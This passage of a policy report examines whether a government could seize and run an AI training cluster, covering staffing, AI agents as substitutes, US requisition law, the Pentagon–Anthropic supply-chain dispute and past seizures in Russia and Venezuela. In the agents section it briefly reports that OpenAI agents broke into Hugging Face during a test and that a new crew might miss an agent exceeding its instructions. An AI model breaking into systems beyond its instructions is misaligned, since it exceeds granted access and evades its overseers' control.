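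Lockwood says he believes in the public mission more than most people in big technology companies do, but he still calls the idea of an affordable staff absurd. To compete on pay, the government would have to give some specialists more than the president earns. Ambitious people would also have to accept decisions by consensus and colleagues who keep their jobs whatever they do. Work can also stop when Congress fails to pass a budget. This happened to Lockwood when he was a contractor, and his employer kept paying him. He expects more AI specialists to leave government than join it until pay, mission and culture all improve.

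Lockwood's argument is strong against a permanent public rival to OpenAI but weaker against a requisition, which might need 30 cluster engineers and a few dozen others for some months. People who would never take a government career might accept a posting of that length, particularly in a war. The national laboratories already avoid some of the problem, since much of their staff works for contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, and not for the civil service. Lockwood approves of such partnerships, and in his later notes he recommends that the government plan for constant turnover and use sabbaticals and joint appointments. But these are ways of sharing people with industry, which would be hard to arrange while the government was seizing one of the industry's data centres.

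### Companies that could send people

Cloud companies employ the largest pool of engineers who have run AI clusters for other people. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer had 14,400 Nvidia H100s in 2023, and Oracle runs data centres for OpenAI. Either company could lend 30 engineers fairly easily. These engineers are used to their own company's control software, which a seized site would lack, so they might spend the first weeks on basic tools. The companies would have more reason to hesitate, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and because taking over a competitor's data centre would remind their customers that someone could do the same to them.

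Only the manufacturer's engineers can do some jobs, such as unlocking a server or repairing signed firmware. HPE's and AMD's engineers know Lux at least as well as Oak Ridge's do. But a manufacturer's field engineers cover many customers, and their expertise mostly doesn't extend to a customer's own training program. DeepSeek's training run failed even with Huawei engineers on site.

A rival AI company is the only candidate with enough training-systems engineers and researchers. It may also want the machines. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that before the lease of Colossus 1, Anthropic was so short of compute that it had imposed aggressive limits on its users. jhallard sorts laboratories by how capable they are and how willing they are to do what the government asks, and assumes for the sake of argument that none starts out both capable and willing.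 The government would then have to choose between strengthening a willing but weaker company and pressuring a capable but unwilling one. Giving the willing company the seized cluster would strengthen it but would not make up for weaker researchers.

The rival would also have to take its people off its own projects. If the drives they worked on still held the owner's code and weights, they would see a competitor's secrets. Other laboratories would notice, and might start moving their most valuable files out of the government's reach. A government that wanted the industry's cooperation later would do well to remove the owner's code and weights before a competitor's staff arrived.

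Military contractors employ many people with security clearances and have experience running computers under government rules, but they have less experience with AI. For example, General Dynamics' information-technology business runs the twin supercomputers that produce the US National Weather Service's forecasts. Each is roughly a twentieth as powerful as Lux and uses ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Such a contractor could manage the site, the accounts and the paperwork, and it could pay more than the civil service. But it would have to compete with every other employer for people who can train models.

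The most likely crew would therefore combine the old facilities staff, cluster engineers from a laboratory or cloud company, the manufacturers' specialists and, for any serious training, a team from one of the owner's rivals. Coordinating these groups would be hard, as it was for the five organisations on Lablup's cluster, even though they all wanted the job to succeed.

### Staff who refuse, leave or slow down

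Keeping the owner's staff would be better than replacing them, but governments have little power to order private employees to remain in their jobs. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In jhallard's account, many leading researchers already have tens of millions of dollars and so have little need to stay, and he thinks mission, prestige and interesting problems matter more to them than another million. Senior OpenAI staff gave up a good deal when they left to found Anthropic over disagreements about safety. Technicians and cluster engineers are more likely to stay because they generally have less money and fewer offers, but they are also the easiest for a government to replace.

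The public record contains more protests than departures. Brookings recounts that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the staff threatened in a letter to leave en masse and got him back. Nearly all of them signed, and Microsoft had offered to hire them, so the threat was credible and carried little risk for them. Hardly anyone had to leave. The dispute was also about who ran the company, not work for the state.

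A closer comparison is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped to analyse drone footage. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned over it, according to news reports. Google decided not to renew the contract. The letter may have achieved more than the resignations did, but Google could drop the contract and keep its other business. A government that had already seized a data centre would be harder to embarrass.

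Losing a dozen people would not stop a data centre at a company with tens of thousands of employees, but it could be serious for a single laboratory if they were researchers. In jhallard's invented scenario, three or four important departures in a month, beginning with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, are enough to cause disruption. The people who remain have to take over systems they did not build, and managers spend their time on reorganisation. Project Maven makes departures on that scale believable, but it does not show whether the few who left would be the ones a project could not do without.

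People can also stay and do less. In jhallard's scenario they stop working late, communicate more slowly and formally, and write documents to protect themselves instead of taking the initiative. An outside manager would find this very hard to detect. Meta's engineers, who wanted their run to succeed, sometimes needed several days to trace a fault to one machine. If a reluctant engineer took a week to trace a similar fault, nobody above him would know whether he was stalling. Deliberate damage could go undetected for the same reason.

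A government does have some hold over these people because, as jhallard points out, many employees of leading laboratories depend on visas, which officials can speed up or refuse. But if a government made the seized site a classified project, its own clearance rules might exclude the same people. An essay in the Cairo Review describes a similar difficulty in China, where the state can compel companies far more easily. It predicts that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to compute, if it lost its best researchers or answered mainly to officials. Chinese policy documents stress pay, mobility between employers and support for private firms, which suggests that Beijing does not expect commands alone to produce good models.

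### AI agents as substitutes

jhallard raises the main objection to his own case. He expects AI to take over support and operations first, then software engineering, and he leaves open whether it will replace the core researchers. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when a government squeezes it. One in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments have decades of practice in managing those. In that case a patient government could wait until the staff's leverage had gone. It is also possible that the last 50 people keep theirs indefinitely.

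The laboratories' own figures from 2026 suggest that this is happening quickly but is far from complete. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

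An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, but they fit jhallard's expectation that agents will take over engineering before research judgement. That order would help a requisitioning government, because a new crew's work in the first weeks is mostly engineering. Agents could write installation scripts, read error logs and compare network settings across thousands of servers. They cannot reconnect a coolant pipe, and someone still has to check their work.

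The most capable AI agents, however, may belong to the company whose cluster the government has just taken. Anthropic or OpenAI could close the crew's accounts remotely. As a small precedent, jhallard mentions that xAI's staff used Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off. Seizing the weights as well would not help at the start, because the crew could not run the model on the cluster until part of it was working. The crew could first set up a few servers by hand, or run the model on government machines elsewhere.

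Otherwise it would have to rent agents from another company or use open-weight ones. The lag of open-weight models matters more here than it does for translation or sorting documents. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, its models went from leading almost none of the company's research work to leading a quarter of it in six months. Part of that rise must have come from people learning to use the tools, which a new crew would also have to do. An open-weight agent that trailed by six months might still be very useful for installing software, but much less useful for rescuing a training run.

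Agents with administrator passwords would be dangerous on a cluster that nobody present fully understood. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI's own staff were running. A new crew would know less about the cluster's normal activity, so it would be less likely to notice an agent that had gone beyond its instructions.

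## Whether the law can compel cooperation

If a government cannot easily replace the owner's engineers, it might try ordering them to help. American law makes it much easier to compel a company than a person. The president can require a company to serve the government ahead of its other customers. He also has older and weaker powers to take over the company's buildings and machines, but almost no power to keep an unwilling civilian at work.

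### Ordering a company to provide compute

The strongest of these powers is in Title I of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president place priority orders with any company he finds capable of filling them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by making a cloud company set aside a fifth of its capacity. Because the Act covers services, the government could order computing time without taking the machines. The purpose must be national defence, but the definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is broad and includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

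Under the Act, the president must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The same report describes these findings as a requirement for using Title I generally. Rationing all the country's accelerators would require them, but an order for time on one company's cluster probably wouldn't.

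The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. A supplier can also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing time every day, so they would have little ground for refusal. A laboratory that trains models on its own cluster and has never rented it out would have a better argument.

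The criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying an order is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at SpaceX's sites, which would cover the fine in about 20 seconds. The government can also seek a court injunction, which would put more pressure on a large company because a judge can keep raising the fines for defying it. Under Section 707 of the Act, a company also does not owe damages if filling the government's order makes it break a contract with someone else, so SpaceX could displace a tenant without paying for the breach.

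A priority order would leave the owner running the site, with its own passwords, technicians and support contracts. But the government could direct the staff only through their managers. Title I excludes "contracts of employment" from the contracts the president can prioritize, so he can't use it to make an engineer take or keep a job.

Most of the Act also has an expiry date, which is very probably now 11 December 2026. Congress has extended the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950. In August 2026 a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date from 30 September to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the wider bill in early September, and the version printed in the Congressional Record (2026) when the House took it up still had a division of that name.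 Any use of Title I after 11 December would need another extension.

Congress has missed the deadline to renew the Defense Production Act before, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies then couldn't issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ordinary ones, but they could arguably still place orders under contracts that already had priority. During a lapse, a government that wanted compute would therefore depend on contracts it had already signed.

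Congress may also narrow the power. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. At present the president decides for himself when an order is necessary.

### Information and voluntary help

The government can also use the Act to demand information from "any person", including an individual engineer. Officials have mostly used this power to survey industries, and the 2023 executive order relied on it to make companies report their largest clusters. A government might try to use it to get a site's cabling plans, repair logs or passwords. Nobody has tested whether the power extends to these, and the owner would surely object. Even if the power does extend to these, it could make an engineer answer questions but not repair anything.

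Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act only help companies that want to take part. They let competing companies share plans and divide up work under government supervision when national defence requires it, which would normally risk breaking antitrust law. Cloud companies and AI laboratories could agree in advance to lend engineers and spare parts to a site in trouble. The section on these agreements doesn't expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

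The Act also provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into its service in an emergency. They are volunteers too. The House bill would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise", which could include people who run clusters. The bill's other provisions on workers would fund recruitment, training and retention, and none would compel anyone to work.

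### Taking the machines

The Act originally contained a power much closer to requisition. Title II let the president take equipment, materials and facilities needed for national defence, with compensation. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the title on settling labour disputes, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president could therefore not use Title II of the Defense Production Act to seize a data centre today.

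An older provision survives in the selective service law, which Congress passed in 1948 to run the military draft. The president may order articles or materials for the armed forces from any company able to produce them. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the government may seize and run its plant. The government must pay fair compensation, and company officers who wilfully refuse can go to prison for up to three years. A separate law on industrial mobilisation, dating from 1916, lets the government seize plants that make arms or military supplies, but only in wartime or when war is imminent.

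It is unclear whether either law covers a data centre. Congress had factories and mines in mind, and both laws concern goods, whereas computing time is a service. The government could argue that a trained model or a set of results is an article, and that a data centre is the plant that produces it. A court might accept this argument in wartime. The selective service provision leaves ordinary employment law in place, so the staff of a seized plant could still resign.

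The leading case on seizure without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Truman's lawyers admitted that he hadn't met the conditions of the two seizure laws then available, the selective service provision and Title II. In 1947, Congress had considered giving the government a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

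Lawyers now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*, which said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. *Youngstown* therefore doesn't prevent Congress from authorising the seizure of compute. The justices in the majority disagreed about whether a president could ever seize property on his own authority. Justice Tom Clark thought that he could in a grave emergency, if Congress had set no procedure for him to follow. The government would argue that Congress has never dealt with data centres, and an owner would reply that Congress chose to let its requisition power lapse.

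Foreign owners have less protection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can freeze foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Freezing a cluster would stop its owner from using it, which may be all the government wants, but wouldn't let the government run its own jobs there. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who helped the other side.

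### What a taking would cost

If a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, which for temporary use of a site is normally the market rent. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for capacity, which gives a rough idea of that rent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its Defense Production Act work in the 2027 budget year, so renting the same capacity for a year would use about half of that request. A priority order would cost about the same, because the government has to pay the supplier's normal price.

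A seizure could also cost the government more if officials copied a laboratory's weights and training code from the drives. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property for which the government owes compensation, so the bill might include the value of the weights and code, which would be very hard to assess. The laboratory probably couldn't stop officials from using the code, however, because under federal law copyright owners can only claim money when the government copies their work.

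A tenant might get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer with a contract to buy steel at a low price lost its deliveries. The Supreme Court decided in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A company that buys computing time, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, could lose its capacity without compensation in the same way. A tenant that leased the building or the machines would have a stronger claim to compensation.

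### Why an order hardly reaches an engineer

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) and *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down state laws that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. Courts also refuse to order anyone to perform a contract for personal service, partly because a judge can't supervise the quality of reluctant work. Most American employees can also resign at any time.

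Congress kept the freedom to quit even in emergency labour laws. A 1943 law made it a crime to encourage a strike in a plant that the government had seized, but it protected individuals who only stopped working. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a court halt a strike for up to 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, but does not require anyone to work without consent. Most AI engineers have no union, so a government would worry more about resignations than a strike.

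The law can punish a person who does harm when leaving a job. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's main network. It kept running, but for 12 days nobody else could administer it. Childs gave up the passwords while in jail, and a jury later convicted him of a computer crime. But he was defying his employer. An engineer who withheld a company's passwords from the government would be following the company's instructions, so a court order against the company would be more useful than prosecuting the engineer.

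Military conscription is the main exception to the ban on compelled work, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1918. The power to draft ended in 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. The Selective Service System, which would run a draft, has a standby plan for medical staff but no comparable published plan for computer engineers. People on temporary work visas don't have to register, so a draft would miss many of the specialists the government wanted.

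France has gone further in compelling civilians to work. When an emergency threatens public order, a prefect, the central government's representative in a department, can requisition goods and services together with the people needed to run them. During the refinery strikes of October 2022, prefects ordered named workers at two fuel depots back to work. Anyone who refused risked six months in prison and a fine of €10,000.

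French courts limit the power to what the emergency requires. In 2010 a court suspended an order that covered nearly all the staff of the Grandpuits refinery near Paris, because it would have restored something close to normal operation. A few days later, France's highest administrative court upheld a narrower order at a fuel depot. A French prefect could probably summon enough technicians to keep a data centre cool, at least if hospitals or public services relied on it. Ordering a research team to train a new model would be much harder to justify. The researchers could also do no more than the order demanded, a problem jhallard expects even without an order.

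### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon was already an Anthropic customer when the two fell out in early 2026. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions. Hegseth's threat in February to invoke the Defense Production Act raised a question no court had answered: whether the government can use a priority order to change what a company sells.

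The easier demand would have been for the same model without the contractual limits. Anthropic was clearly able to supply the model, since it was already doing so. It could have replied that the limits were part of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer must accept under the Commerce Department's rules. The government could have answered that the president may allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and that an agency's rules can't reduce a power that Congress gave him.

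A demand to retrain the model so that it refused fewer requests would have been harder to defend, because the retrained model didn't exist and a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government's best precedent is from 2020, when President Trump used the Act to have General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never made. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused. Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how its model answers.

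The nearest case on altering a product came in 2016, when the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that making it write the software was compelled speech. Some of its engineers told the *New York Times* that they might refuse to do the work or resign. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on it.

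Shortly after threatening to force Anthropic to supply the military, the government tried to remove it from military supply. At the end of February the president and Hegseth issued directives against the company, and on 3 March Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which meant the government could bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products on defence work.

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the other. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. Her order, quoted by the radio station WFMD, left officials free to take any lawful action they could have taken on 27 February, presumably including a priority order. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively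 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government could stop buying a model that didn't suit it. The Pentagon instead reaffirmed the supply-risk designation in June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too.

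On 27 August the California court permanently blocked the designation it was considering. It found that the Pentagon had misused the law and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

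Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference mainly to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

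The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and that Claude had refused some officials' requests. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she thought this law also required malicious intent. According to the case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a risk, but this is probably a mistake, since it would be an odd reason to dissent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

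Neither court decided whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act. The D.C. Circuit's approach would encourage a government to try, because the majority resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour on national security grounds. But its reasoning also shows why compelled retraining is unattractive. If a developer's influence over its model is a security risk when the developer only disagrees about contract terms, the risk is greater when the developer is forced to retrain the model.

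Exclusion can still pressure other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with government operations. A cloud company with large defence contracts might accept a request for compute to avoid exclusion. The threat would matter less to a company with few government customers, and carrying it out would leave the government with fewer suppliers.

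### The reports about Nvidia

In November 2026 officials reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to influence who ran Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November. The *Washington Post* then reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the Act as leverage over the board before it decided.

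A Pentagon official told *Newsweek* that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor Feinberg had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The other accounts repeat the *Post*'s reporting without independently confirming it, and even they leave it unclear whether anyone mentioned the Act to Nvidia. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that the board didn't regard the discussions as a threat, according to a person familiar with its thinking. So the discussions are plausible but unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence that the government issued an order.

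President Trump said publicly that he had persuaded the board, so his own pressure isn't in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* notes that the Act doesn't explicitly let a president choose a chief executive. The supposed threat was to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. A government could use the same threat to make a data-centre owner more cooperative. The tactic works on managers, and it works best when their company has shareholders and other customers to worry about. It could not have made Huang himself return if he hadn't wanted to.

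### Ordering a service or seizing the hardware

| Power | Machines | Company | People | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Stay with the owner | Must accept and fill the order | Reached only through their employer | Very probably runs to 11 December 2026 |
| Allocation | Owner sets aside capacity | Must comply | Reached only through their employer | Same |
| Demand for information | Not covered | Must provide records | Must answer questions, but need not work | Same |
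| Voluntary agreement | Whatever members offer | Only if willing | Only if willing | Doesn't expire |
| Title II requisition | Government could take them | Received compensation | Free to resign | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Selective service seizure | Government takes the plant if the company refuses or fails to fill an order | Receives compensation | Free to resign | In force, but untested on data centres |

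Under United States law, the president can more easily order a company to provide computing than seize its data centre. An existing statute explicitly covers orders for services. To seize the data centre, he would have to argue that a law about goods covers computing, or ask Congress for a new law. Even the selective service law allows seizure only after he has placed an order and the company has refused or failed to fill it. He could also issue an order within days, and the site would keep running during any legal dispute.

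The government would have more reason to seize the site if the owner were foreign or likely to sabotage it, or if the only aim were to shut the machines down. In other cases, seizure would release the owner from the duty to keep the site running and leave a new crew to deal with locked servers, missing keys and unfamiliar equipment.

An order to supply computing power is also easier to enforce than an order to train a good model. The government could order 100,000 working GPUs for six months, available 95 percent of the time, and a judge could tell from the records whether the company had complied. Nobody could define a good model as clearly in an order. If the model turned out badly, the company could blame the data, the training settings or bad luck, and the government would have trouble proving otherwise.

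## What past seizures of complex industries show

There is no public record of a government seizing a large AI cluster from an unwilling owner, so the evidence has to come from ordinary computing and from oil, shipping, nuclear power and railways. A seized industry often loses its customers, suppliers or credit at the same time as its engineers, and those losses can stop the work even if the remaining staff know what to do. The loss of engineers may therefore not explain everything that went wrong after a takeover.

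### Russia's abandoned servers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western companies left the country and the main server makers stopped selling there. On 9 March the digital ministry met Yandex, Sberbank and other Russian companies with a lot of computing power. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the authorities were ready to buy capacity from commercial data centres and take over the IT resources of companies that had announced they were leaving. Its sources thought public agencies could run short of servers within two months. Some agencies had lost foreign cloud services, and city surveillance systems were using more and more capacity. OODA Loop's *Russia Faces IT Crisis With Only Two Months of Data Storage Capacity* gives a translation of the report.

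The ministry told Kommersant that it was still analysing the situation and foresaw no critical shortage, according to Blocks and Files' *Could Russia plug the cloud gap with abandoned Western tech?*. If a shortage did come, the newspaper's source expected officials to lease spare capacity from data-centre companies under simplified rules.

There is no public evidence that officials then took over any departing company's servers. About a month later VK, which owns the social network VKontakte, asked the ministry to help it buy "tens of thousands of servers", according to The Moscow Times. Mezha.Media reported that even second-hand machines had sold out in early March. VK's request suggests that officials had no large stock of servers to share, though they might have seized some and kept them for public agencies.

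The abandoned machines would have been of modest value anyway. Blocks and Files notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had no data centres in Russia, so the likely targets were servers that other companies had installed for their own use. A data-centre analyst told the site that officials could have put them to work in two to three months, because the buildings and network connections already existed. Andrew Sinclair of iomart, a British hosting company, called that timetable an extreme challenge. He expected competent owners to erase everything before they left, and perhaps to disable the devices permanently. A new operator would also have to check the machines for hidden security flaws. If a government lets its interest in a cluster become public, the owner has the same chance to erase or disable it.

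Russia looked for computing power in other ways. The ministry proposed letting telecoms companies store less of their users' traffic, Data Center Dynamics reported. Officials also chose Rostelecom, the state telecoms company, to run a new cloud service for businesses, according to ICT.Moscow's *Unified Cloud for Business Managed by Rostelecom to be Created in Russia* (2022). Russian chip designers could not fill the gap. Taiwanese factories had made almost all of their processors, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the main manufacturer, TSMC, turned down their contracts because of sanctions.

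Imports mattered most. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* traces Intel and AMD processors to Russia through shell companies in Hong Kong, and cites a count of 35,000 servers delivered in 2024. Russian media have claimed that supply is back to its pre-sanctions level, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian media claims server and storage supply has returned to pre-sanctions levels* treats this claim with caution. Computer Weekly's *In conflict* reports that data-centre capacity was still very short in 2025.

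Russia apparently didn't seize the servers, but its companies had to run Western technology without the makers' help. Researchers at HSE, a Moscow university, found that companies could keep using foreign software for several years, though without updates or official support and with a greater risk that the maker would switch it off remotely. Igor Kalganov, head of the Russian IT group T1, said in Kommersant's *Индустрия 4.0* (2022) that requests for help with important systems rose sharply after suppliers such as SAP and Oracle left. There were also fewer people to answer them, as Sherman (2024) repeats a Russian minister's estimate that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022.

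*Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026), by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports that equipment failures had affected about 20 percent of Russia's commercial data centres by April 2026. The figure may be too high, because Ukraine is at war with Russia and the agency relies on unnamed people in the industry. The report describes failures in batteries, generators and cooling systems that are 10 to 15 years old. If it is roughly right, the loss of suppliers took about four years to cause widespread breakdowns. An AI cluster would run into trouble much sooner, because its chips fail every day. The Russian companies also already had their own passwords, settings and staff, which a government seizing a cluster might not.

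### INTESA and Venezuela's oil company

Venezuela took over computer systems that a contractor ran. In the 1990s the state oil company, PDVSA, moved its IT department into INTESA, a joint venture in which the American technology company SAIC held 60 percent and PDVSA the rest. INTESA ran PDVSA's networks and business software, and four-fifths of its employees worked on PDVSA's premises.

The fullest account is OPIC's *Memorandum of Determinations* (2004). OPIC, a US government agency, had insured SAIC's investment, and it paid SAIC $6 million after deciding that Venezuela had expropriated that investment. Lorenzetti, in *PDVSA seeks arbitration to settle INTESA expropriation dispute*, reports that PDVSA's lawyer called this a political decision in favour of a company with powerful friends in Washington. OPIC had a financial reason to reject the claim, but it answered to a government on bad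 terms with Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez.

PDVSA had already let INTESA's contract expire in June 2002, and the two sides were negotiating over SAIC's shares while INTESA kept working. The contract provided for an orderly separation in which INTESA would continue its services for up to six months, hand over all PDVSA's data and the documentation for its systems, and sell PDVSA some of the equipment.

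A national strike against Chávez began on 2 December, and PDVSA's employees joined it the next day. PDVSA and INTESA had just agreed a contingency plan for INTESA's staff to keep critical systems running during the strike by logging in remotely. On 11 December PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez, ordered INTESA to shut off all remote access and support the systems on site. But soldiers and PDVSA's security staff then kept INTESA's employees out of the buildings.

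PDVSA's own IT managers protested at once. One wrote that remote access was essential for even minimal service. The managers and INTESA asked Rodríguez to let a small group of approved INTESA employees log in, but he refused and also had the phone lines for remote access disconnected.

According to OPIC, the military effectively shut down PDVSA's computer systems, and the company worked by hand until it restored them. OPIC doesn't say how long that took. On 8 January PDVSA was still demanding administrator codes for its main business software, made by SAP. Four days later more than 1,000 INTESA employees signed a resolution to stop working for PDVSA, because they could not reach their workplaces and soldiers had intimidated them. On 19 January Chávez announced that about 100 INTESA employees had joined the military in moving the work back into PDVSA. By June PDVSA had taken over or contracted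 out all of INTESA's former work.

Chávez instead blamed the breakdown on sabotage. The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Chavez Says He’s Gaining Over Foes* reports that he accused INTESA of joining a sabotage campaign and deliberately blocking PDVSA's computers. In a speech that OPIC quotes, he said that INTESA's people had begun to shut systems down by remote control and the government had to isolate them. OPIC reviewed hundreds of pages of letters, support logs and daily reports, and found no evidence of this. SAIC supplied much of that material, so it may not be complete. But OPIC also noted that PDVSA kept asking INTESA for full service, which seems unlikely if PDVSA believed INTESA was sabotaging its systems.

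If OPIC is right, PDVSA shut out the people who knew its systems before it had anyone to replace them, and INTESA did not lock it out. Replacing them fully took about six months, as long as the orderly separation in the contract would have taken, but PDVSA had to work by hand for part of that time. PDVSA also had advantages that a government with a seized cluster might lack, since INTESA's original staff had come from PDVSA and much of the software was a commercial product that other specialists knew.

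A government that cut a seized cluster's outside connection to protect its data would also stop the owner's staff from helping. It could instead copy the compromise the PDVSA managers proposed and give a few named people supervised access. It would still have to trust them, because a supervisor who didn't know the system might not recognise a harmful command in time.

### What the strike did to oil output

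The strike stopped most of Venezuela's oil production, so it is a better measure of what a company loses when its staff leave. RANE's *Venezuela Producing Oil Amid Political Unrest* (2014) says production fell from 3 million barrels a day to 150,000, or 5 percent of the earlier level. *Energy Security* (2006), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates the loss at about 2.3 million barrels a day. Shore and Hackworth's *Impacts of the Venezuelan Crude Oil Production Loss* puts it at almost 3 million. The higher estimates may be for the worst weeks and GAO's for the whole strike.

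PDVSA had customers throughout. Shore and Hackworth, writing for the US Energy Information Administration, found that American refineries affiliated with PDVSA took nearly all the oil that Venezuela could still ship. Other refineries had to look for substitutes in Mexico, the North Sea and the Middle East. So this collapse happened because people weren't working, not because of a boycott.

PDVSA then lost many of those people for good. Rodríguez said that 18,000 of its 33,000 employees had abandoned their posts. *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003) quotes a dismissed manager who denied this and said he had been helping to keep the company partly running until Rodríguez fired him. GAO gives a lower figure, reporting that Chávez ordered the firing of up to 40 percent of the workforce.

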